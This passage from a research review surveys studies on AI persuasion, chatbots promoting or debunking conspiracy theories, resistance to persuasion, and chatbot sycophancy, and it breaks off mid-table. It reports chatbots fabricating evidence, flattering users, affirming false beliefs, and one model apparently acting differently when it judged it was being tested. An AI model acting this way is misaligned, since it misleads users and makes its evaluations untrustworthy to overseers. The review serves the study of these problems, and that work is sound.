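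Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They paid the debaters to research the issues for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. The AI also wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the debaters, who had by then been coached.

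Slowing a chatbot down and shortening its replies changes more than the number of claims, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't show that the number of claims alone made the difference. It is also unclear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might persuade a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. Some people may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. They would be wrong to do so if the chatbot had been told to argue one side, just as the parent was wrong to treat one-sided reports about the vaccine as unfiltered.

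The method makes chatbots less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate overall, but telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to fabricate evidence, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

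In the 2026 experiments, people were barely more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders.

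### Conspiracy theories, for and against

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later.

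In 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about this study. According to the notice, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the reduction is still about 20%.

Several follow-up studies suggest that facts are what change people's minds. *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations tailored to a person's values reduced belief no more than conversations tailored to the claims, but both reduced it more than just stating that the claim was wrong. The messenger seems to matter less. In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human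 expert*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a person. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that chatbots can also counter conspiracy theories that are only beginning to spread.

The same method works in the other direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0-to-100 scale in the first three of their four experiments.

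| Chatbot | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

One participant put the chance that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49%. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, the participant's estimate rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Corrections generally worked well. In the first experiment, they left people 5.8 points less convinced than at the start.

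Instructing the chatbot to be accurate weakened its case for conspiracy theories, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against them. The instruction did not remove the effect, since a chatbot can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context. A fourth experiment compared models from four companies. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among people whose chatbot was supposed to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

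In the first two experiments, people thought the chatbot that promoted the theory was less adversarial and made better arguments than the one that opposed it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting chatbot was affirming something these people already half believed. But nobody in the experiments was a firm believer, so the results do not show whether a chatbot can make a convinced person more certain.

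### Recognising an attempt to persuade

People who cannot tell true claims from false ones might still protect themselves by noticing that someone is trying to persuade them. Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994) is the standard account of how this works. It proposes that people respond to a sales pitch by drawing on what they know about the subject, the seller and persuasion itself. Recognising a tactic changes how they interpret it. A shop assistant's compliment on a jacket is pleasant until the customer remembers that the assistant earns commission. The customer then starts to think about the assistant's motives and may discount the compliment, but can still buy the jacket. Friestad and Wright thought of persuasion knowledge as a way for people to pursue their own goals, which sometimes means accepting good advice from someone who stands to gain.

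The model is a framework rather than a treatment, so it has no single effect size. It implies that the protection can fail when people are too busy to think about motives. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) tested this in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*. People who played a customer, and so had to attend to a conversation, were less likely to suspect a flattering salesperson than people who only watched. The difference disappeared when the ulterior motive was obvious. Someone absorbed in a long exchange with a chatbot is in the same position as the customer.

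Disclosure has not stopped chatbots from persuading people. The voters in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and their preferences still shifted. Because every group knew this, the study cannot show whether knowing it reduced the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not reduce its persuasive effect, though such a label does not disclose that the message is meant to persuade.

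### Forewarning

A forewarning tells people that a persuasive message is coming, and often which side it will take. In *Warning, Distraction, and Resistance to Influence* (1965), Freedman and Sears had teenagers listen to a talk arguing that teenagers should not be allowed to drive. Some learned the topic ten minutes ahead, some two minutes ahead and some only as the talk began. The earlier the warning, the less the talk persuaded them.

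Petty and Cacioppo (1977), in *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion*, asked students to write down their thoughts before a speech. Students who expected the speech to oppose their view began to produce counterarguments before they heard it, and it then persuaded them less. Students who had been thinking about the topic without a warning also resisted. The warning evidently helps by giving people a reason to prepare.

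*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) statistically pooled the results of many studies in two meta-analyses. On average, a warning made people less open to the message once they received it, especially when the topic mattered to them. Before the message arrived, however, a warning sometimes moved people toward the speaker's position, apparently because they did not want to look gullible when the speech changed their minds. Most of this research measured attitudes in the same session, so it provides little evidence of how long the resistance lasts.

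Preparing counterarguments does not by itself sharpen judgement, because a person can prepare them just as easily against a sound argument. Forewarning also depends on the message opposing what the person thinks. A parent who doubts a vaccine can prepare her objections if she learns that a chatbot will defend it. If she learns that the chatbot will agree with her, the only position left to argue against is her own. Researchers including Orchinik and Rand have since tested warnings on chatbots.

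### Inoculation

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could be made resistant to persuasion much as a vaccine makes them resistant to disease. He tested this with beliefs that Americans had rarely heard challenged, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People who first read weak attacks on such a belief, together with rebuttals, held on to it better when they later faced a strong attack.

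Recent versions of inoculation teach people to recognise a manipulative technique instead of a particular argument. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about five techniques, including emotional language, scapegoating and false dilemmas. After laboratory tests, they ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, which nearly a million people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some viewers got a single question asking them to identify the technique in a made-up headline. They answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often than people who had not seen the videos.

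People can learn to recognize a manipulation technique without getting better at judging what is true. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024), a video about emotional language helped people spot emotional manipulation, but it helped them distinguish true headlines from false ones only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. The benefits also fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effects of texts and videos can last about a month and those of games tend to fade sooner, though reminders can extend them.

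Critics also suspect that inoculation makes people distrust everything. Suppose someone sees ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true ones and five of the false ones. After a lesson, she believes six and three. She falls for two fewer false headlines but rejects two more true ones, so she still makes seven mistakes. She has become more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reported this pattern in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, a reanalysis of earlier experiments. However, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covers 33 experiments, found that inoculation improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news without raising general suspicion.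 The larger body of evidence favours inoculation, but not every exercise called inoculation will improve people's judgement.

### Media literacy and fact-checkers' labels

Media-literacy lessons teach people to check who published a story, what evidence it gives and whether other sources agree. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested a very short version, Facebook's tips for spotting false news, in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*. The tips widened the gap between people's accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% among well-educated Indians. Some of the benefit remained several weeks later in the United States, but not in India. In a mostly rural part of northern India, the tips had no effect.

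Longer courses may work even when tips don't. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned villages in the Indian state of Bihar to either misinformation classes or English lessons, with more than 13,500 teenagers taking part. The misinformation classes made students better at distinguishing true claims from false ones, and the improvement lasted at least four months. Most adults would spend far less time on a lesson about a chatbot than such a course requires.

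Literacy lessons can also make people more suspicious in general. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but they also tended to reduce belief in true ones.

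Readers have less to do when a claim carries a fact-checker's label, because someone else has already judged it. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) reports 21 experiments testing labels with 14,133 Americans. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Participants could still see the labels when they responded, so these results are not evidence of a lasting change in judgement.

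Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) found in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* that a general warning about misleading articles also lowered belief in true headlines, while labels on specific false headlines did not. But Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when only some false headlines have warnings, people find the unlabelled false ones slightly more believable. Chatbot replies are harder to label than headlines because a fact-checker cannot review them in advance.

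### Flattery that people see through

All these methods are based on the assumption that recognising an influence weakens it. *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (Chan and Sengupta, 2010) describes a case in which this was only partly true. Students in Hong Kong read a leaflet from a new clothing shop that praised their sense of style and invited them to come and buy something. The leaflet was plainly a mass mailing with a commercial motive. Students discounted the praise when they had time to consider their opinion of the shop, but their opinion was more favourable when they had to answer quickly. The quick reaction also predicted later behaviour better than the considered one, including how likely students thought they were to shop there when asked again three days later.

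Chan and Sengupta argue that the initial warm reaction persists alongside the discounted judgement and can take over once the person stops thinking about the motive behind the leaflet. Fogg and Nass (1997) found a similar response to computers in *Silicon Sycophants*, where people played a guessing game with a computer that praised them. Those who knew the praise was unrelated to how well they played still enjoyed the game and rated the computer about as highly as those who thought the praise was sincere.

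*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 British adults, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. Chatbots told to maintain a position moved people's opinions toward it. Sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with any change in their opinions. However, the researchers did not vary sycophancy at random, and nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, which left few others for comparison. The experiment therefore leaves open whether sycophancy makes people more certain of what they already think.

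People are also poor judges of their own susceptibility. They tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves, a bias W. Phillips Davison named in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). Sun, Pan and Shen's meta-analysis, *Understanding the Third-Person Perception* (2008), found an average difference of about d = 0.65. A parent with this bias could believe a warning about flattering chatbots and still conclude that it was meant for other people.

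In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught students to detect advertisements with bogus experts. Telling students that they were vulnerable to such advertisements did little. The lesson worked much better when the researchers first showed students one of these advertisements, asked how convincing they found it, and then pointed out that it had just fooled them.

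## Why do chatbots agree with their users?

A chatbot can flatter its users even if nobody at the company that built it asked for flattery, unlike the clothing shop's leaflet, which praised students' taste because someone wanted to sell them clothes. Researchers have found several causes, and some explain one kind of agreement better than another.

### What counts as sycophancy

A chatbot could agree with the parent who half suspects a vaccine in several ways. If she writes that vaccines cause autism, it might agree with this false claim, or correct her at first and then give way when she pushes back. If she mentions that she shouted at a nurse, it might validate her conduct by telling her that any loving mother would have done the same. It might praise her for asking questions that other parents are too timid to ask. If she asks how to flush the vaccine's toxins out of her child, it might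 suggest foods and baths, which would accept her framing without stating that there are toxins to flush out.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, sorted 70 papers by whether the chatbot responded to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it did so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with checkable claims. Only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for their work. Researchers have also done little to measure open praise separately, according to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which proposes a test for it.

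Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all the experts thought sycophancy was a significant problem, but they disagreed about what it was. On average, they gave their highest rating to abandoning a correct answer after pushback, while unwarranted praise scored 1.74 and a deferential tone 0.21. According to earlier work that Ye and colleagues review, models represent agreement and praise separately, and researchers can reduce one without reducing the other. A company could therefore train a chatbot to stop praising users excessively and leave it just as likely to endorse a false claim.

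*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two chatbots answering the same question. A mother asks whether she was wrong to tell her daughter "You know nothing, you are young and stupid" during an argument about birth control. Google's Gemini says that she was wrong. It says the daughter may have been disrespectful, but calls the mother's words "deeply hurtful and unproductive". GPT-4o calls the situation complex and emotionally charged, reassures the mother that she is not alone in feeling frustrated, and concludes that she was not at fault. Given the daughter's side of the story, both models tell the daughter that she was not at fault, so GPT-4o gives mother and daughter the same verdict.

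### Raters reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to the human ratings that developers use in training. All five assistants they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, were sycophantic. In Anthropic's training data, human raters sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with a mistaken user to a truthful one, and reward models sometimes scored such replies higher too. Cheng and colleagues later found that preference data also reward subtler kinds of affirmation. Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 89% considered this sort of training the main cause of sycophancy.

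Raters need only a slight preference for agreement, because training can amplify it. Suppose they pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, which is odds of 1.22 to 1. If the reward model learns this preference exactly and training reaches its theoretical optimum, then:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of a penalty that developers add to keep the model close to its starting point. If β is 0.1, the exponent is 10, and 1.22 to the tenth power is about 7. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree about 88% of the time afterwards. These figures are only illustrative, because real training stops short of the optimum and also rewards accuracy, but they show how a chatbot can end up far more agreeable than the people who rated it.

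OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update, which reached all users by 25 April 2025, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

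Before the release, a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released the update. Its launch checks included no test specifically for sycophancy. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. An earlier OpenAI note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

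OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. Still, much like Sharma's raters, the users who tried the update before launch judged single replies or short periods of use, and an agreeable chatbot does well on both.

### Training for warmth

Companies also train chatbots to sound friendly, and this can make them more sycophantic even if nobody rates their replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, and one model each from Mistral and Qwen.

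The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In some versions they added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. In others they added an emotion or a remark about the stakes.

Warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points on plain questions, 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals, in relative terms, to affirm a false belief. For example, a model that had affirmed 25 false beliefs in 100 would now affirm about 35. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), which has the same title,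 gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

Any further training can damage a model, so for comparison Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference in errors. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

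It is unclear why warmth has this effect. Kind people may often avoid contradicting others in the human writing that models learn from, so a model trained to be warm would also learn to avoid disagreeing. If so, training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, might make models warm without this side effect. The study used simpler training than large companies do, which may have exaggerated the effect or missed some of it. But *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found a similar overlap in people's impressions, as chatbots they considered empathetic also tended to seem sycophantic to them. People liked one component of sycophancy, excitement, but disliked fawning.

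### Memory and personalisation

A chatbot that stores facts about its users has more information it can use to agree with them. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with and without a short profile of an invented user, including age, education and personality. The profile generally made the models offer more emotional validation and hedge more. Its effect on whether they challenged users depended on the task. When users asked for personal advice, models with a profile were more likely to challenge the assumptions in the question, often by suggesting how the user's own traits might be contributing to the problem. When users had behaved badly and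 asked whether they were justified, the profile made no difference to how often models accepted their account.

Giving models a profile of the user made them more open to the user's side in debates but did not systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions. The study also included ten-round arguments between two copies of one Qwen model. The copy defending a position abandoned it significantly more often when its opponent argued from invented personal experience than when the opponent's challenges were generic.

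So a profile could help the parent if she asks for advice but hurt her if she argues. But the profiles were only a paragraph long and did not describe anyone's actual beliefs. A chatbot that has stored months of her worries about vaccines would have much more specific information to use, and the experiment did not test this.

### Taking the user's word for it

Chatbots sometimes have good reason to agree with a user. If the parent writes that her child had a severe allergic reaction to the first dose, a chatbot should change its advice about the second. If she writes only that she feels sure the vaccine is dangerous, she has given it very little evidence. In the terms of Bayes' theorem, her report has a high likelihood ratio, while her conviction has one close to 1. A chatbot that gives both the same weight will be sycophantic even if it has no tendency to please people.

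In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that much agreement with false claims arises in this way. They gave four recent models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that a wrong option was right. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. The models followed credible sources much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

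*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* found the same sensitivity to authority using dental X-rays and case descriptions. ChatGPT diagnosed 57.5% of cases correctly when nobody suggested an answer, 43.5% after a misleading cue, and 28.5% when the cue came with apparent authority. Four other commercial chatbots also did worse after the cue, and worse still when it sounded authoritative.

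Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the models were tailoring their answers to their audience. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answer by a similar amount in both cases, whereas a person flattering their boss would probably be franker if the boss wouldn't see the answer.

Despite this result, approval could still be the origin of the behaviour. Training on human ratings could have taught the models to give users' claims too much weight, and they might keep doing so when nobody is watching. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. The experiment also covers only factual questions, and giving claims too much weight would not explain why a chatbot tells the parent that she is unusually perceptive.

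Reducing sycophancy may make models stubborn, though, if sycophancy is partly a failure to weigh evidence. Models that followed users less also followed reliable sources less, and instructions that made a model follow users less also made it follow reliable sources less. In models whose internal workings could be inspected, removing a tiny set of weights (numbers a model learns in training) that supported sycophancy also weakened the models' response to valid corrections.

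### Why measurements disagree

The ELEPHANT benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, measures how often a model affirms users compared with how often people do. Cheng and colleagues collected 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered, gave them to 11 models, and had GPT-4o label every answer. In a sample that three human experts also labeled, GPT-4o's labels matched the experts' majority label at least 83% of the time.

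| Behaviour in answers to requests for advice | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoided giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

These differences are not necessarily harmful. One woman with a baby asked how to be more confident when making friends. A person told her to join a mother-and-baby group, while the model DeepSeek began by validating her feelings. DeepSeek's reply counts as sycophantic on the benchmark, though she may well have welcomed it. Answers from strangers online are also a fairly crude standard of comparison.

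The part of the benchmark that used the mother and daughter avoids this difficulty. It contains 1,591 pairs of opposing accounts like theirs. In each pair, people had judged the original poster to be in the right, and GPT-4o then rewrote the story from the other side. A model might tend to favour parents or children, but it contradicts itself if it finds both sides of the same dispute blameless. On average, the models did so in 48% of pairs.

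In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues measured whether a model changes its answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user disputes it. The three models they tested did so in 58% of cases. This figure includes changes from a wrong answer to the right one, which *SycEval* calls "progressive" sycophancy, though many people would not consider them sycophantic.

Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval and the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. Ye and colleagues explain that the two benchmarks measure different behaviours, and a model can be sycophantic about family quarrels but not about algebra, or the reverse. The tests also used different versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash) and compared it with different models, so the contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that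 researchers had been measuring sycophancy without asking whether people perceived it. The Social Sycophancy Scale was one response to that gap.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Most experiments on users relied on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and companies have reported progress since then. In its June 2026 system card (a report published with a new model), Anthropic said that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also said that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging or moralising, had become slightly more common.

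A company's own tests may not reflect ordinary use if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal activity and concluded that, in 43% of transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and this had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for not estimating how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit covered many kinds of behaviour, so the 43% figure is not specific to sycophancy.

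*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest independent tests. The researchers asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, 30 times per choice, and kept those on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, a user then expressed a preference that contradicted the verdict, without giving a reason. Models reversed their verdicts between 5% and 56% of the time. The small open model Mistral-7B reversed most often, while none of the eight GPT and Gemini models exceeded 17.5%. Reversals were more common on education (39%) and relationships (32%) than on health (13%). Some reversals may be reasonable, since whether a choice is good for someone can depend on what they like.

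One of those GPT models looks much worse in another test. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a set of opinion questions. This figure includes views the model would have expressed anyway, whereas Jiang and colleagues counted only reversals. But the model also yielded on factual questions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to change its answers about common misconceptions, its accuracy was 59.6%. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9%, and instructions to agree lowered it to 8.7%.

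Sonnet 5 also did less well in Shapira and colleagues' experiment than Anthropic's report might suggest. It adopted the user's suggested answer 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the larger Claude Opus 5. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong, so the 78% includes many useful corrections. Opus 5 was also harder to correct. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, it accepted 27% of them, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

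None of these three independent tests covered the most capable models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. They also relied mainly on single questions or short exchanges, whereas a worried parent might talk to a chatbot for hours. In Anthropic's records of real conversations, which Ye and colleagues cite, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back at some point and 9% of the rest. Pushback may have made Claude more sycophantic, or users may push back more in the kinds of conversation where Claude already tended to agree.

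## Do conversations with chatbots make ordinary users more extreme or more certain?

The parent's chatbot may agree with her too readily without changing her beliefs, so scoring its replies cannot show whether her beliefs have changed. Five research teams have therefore run randomised experiments on members of the public, and their results seem to conflict. In some, a few minutes with an agreeable chatbot hardened people's views. In another, a chatbot that plainly favoured each user's side still brought the views of people with opposite leanings closer together.

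### When researchers instruct a chatbot to agree

Steve Rathje and colleagues studied political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version told to affirm their view, another with a version told to question it, and a third with the default version. A control group talked to GPT-4o about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation. A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

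The agreeing chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These shifts are small: on a scale from 0 to 100, a supporter of gun control who started at 75 would end just under 78. The persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved people by 9.4 points. Users of the agreeing chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered the chatbot unbiased, while users of the disagreeing chatbot thought theirs was highly biased.

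Agreement had larger effects when people discussed a quarrel. The 2026 version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The agreeing version of the chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

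On a seven-point scale, people who got agreement rated themselves more in the right than people who got criticism, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, take the initiative to improve things or change their own behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 points in the real ones. The real disputes are probably the better guide, since those participants knew the other person and had lived with the dispute. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

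Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not detectably change how much its agreement swayed them. In one experiment, researchers gave 801 people identical replies, attributed either to an AI or to another person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and thought its advice was worse, but its agreement still swayed them. A warm, chatty style had no more effect on their judgement than a flat, mechanical one. Agreement had a stronger effect when participants thought the adviser was objective, and they often called the agreeing chatbot "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. A user who knows she is talking to software could therefore still mistake its agreement for an impartial judgement. The experiment did not test the more specific warning that chatbots tend to agree with users.

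None of these three experiments had a neutral group. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. Some of the 1.04-point difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot. GPT-4o wrote its replies without being told whose side to take, then removed validating language in a second pass. The five studies involved 3,075 people. In the longest, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, or did not use one. The researchers chose topics on which easy approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

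After talking with the agreeing chatbot, people felt more certain of their views than those who talked with the challenging one, but no more certain than those who talked with the neutral one. They did not become less humble about their opinions or rate themselves further above the average person, although Rathje's results might have suggested they would. In another experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that discussing a conflict once with the agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than discussing it with the neutral chatbot did.

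The agreeing chatbot did leave people less satisfied with their real-world social contact than the neutral one did. After three weeks, they rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), although they spent as much time with others. They were also nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from people close to them. In a shorter study with 592 people, a single agreeable conversation led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18), and to feel more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

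Two other studies in the series suggest why. In one, emotional support and validation mattered much more to people when they came from someone close than from a chatbot, but practical advice mattered about equally from either. In the other, people rated the agreeing chatbot well above the neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), and about the same for practical advice. If the parent's sister would have questioned the parent's fears about the vaccine, a chatbot that makes talking to the sister seem like hard work could indirectly strengthen those fears. No one has tested that last step. The satisfaction result also needs repeating, because it comes from an exploratory measure.

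### What chatbots do without such instructions

Nobody has instructed the parent's chatbot to agree with her, so experiments with unmodified chatbots are more relevant to her. In Rathje's experiments, the unmodified chatbot did not significantly increase the extremity of users' attitudes, although Iyer notes that the researchers had predicted it would. The result does not exclude a small increase, but the hardening of attitudes came from chatbots instructed to agree.

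Batista and Griffiths got a less reassuring result with their version of Wason's number game. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Each of 557 players first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. A GPT-5.1 chatbot then showed a new triple, and the player could revise the guess and the rating. After one more triple, the player gave a final answer.

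Suppose a player guesses that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot instructed to confirm guesses might show 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. One instructed to contradict guesses might show 2-8-14, which fits the rule but not the guess, so the player has to think again. Another version took its triples from a list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. The ordinary chatbot had no instructions about which triples to show.

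| How the chatbot chose triples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
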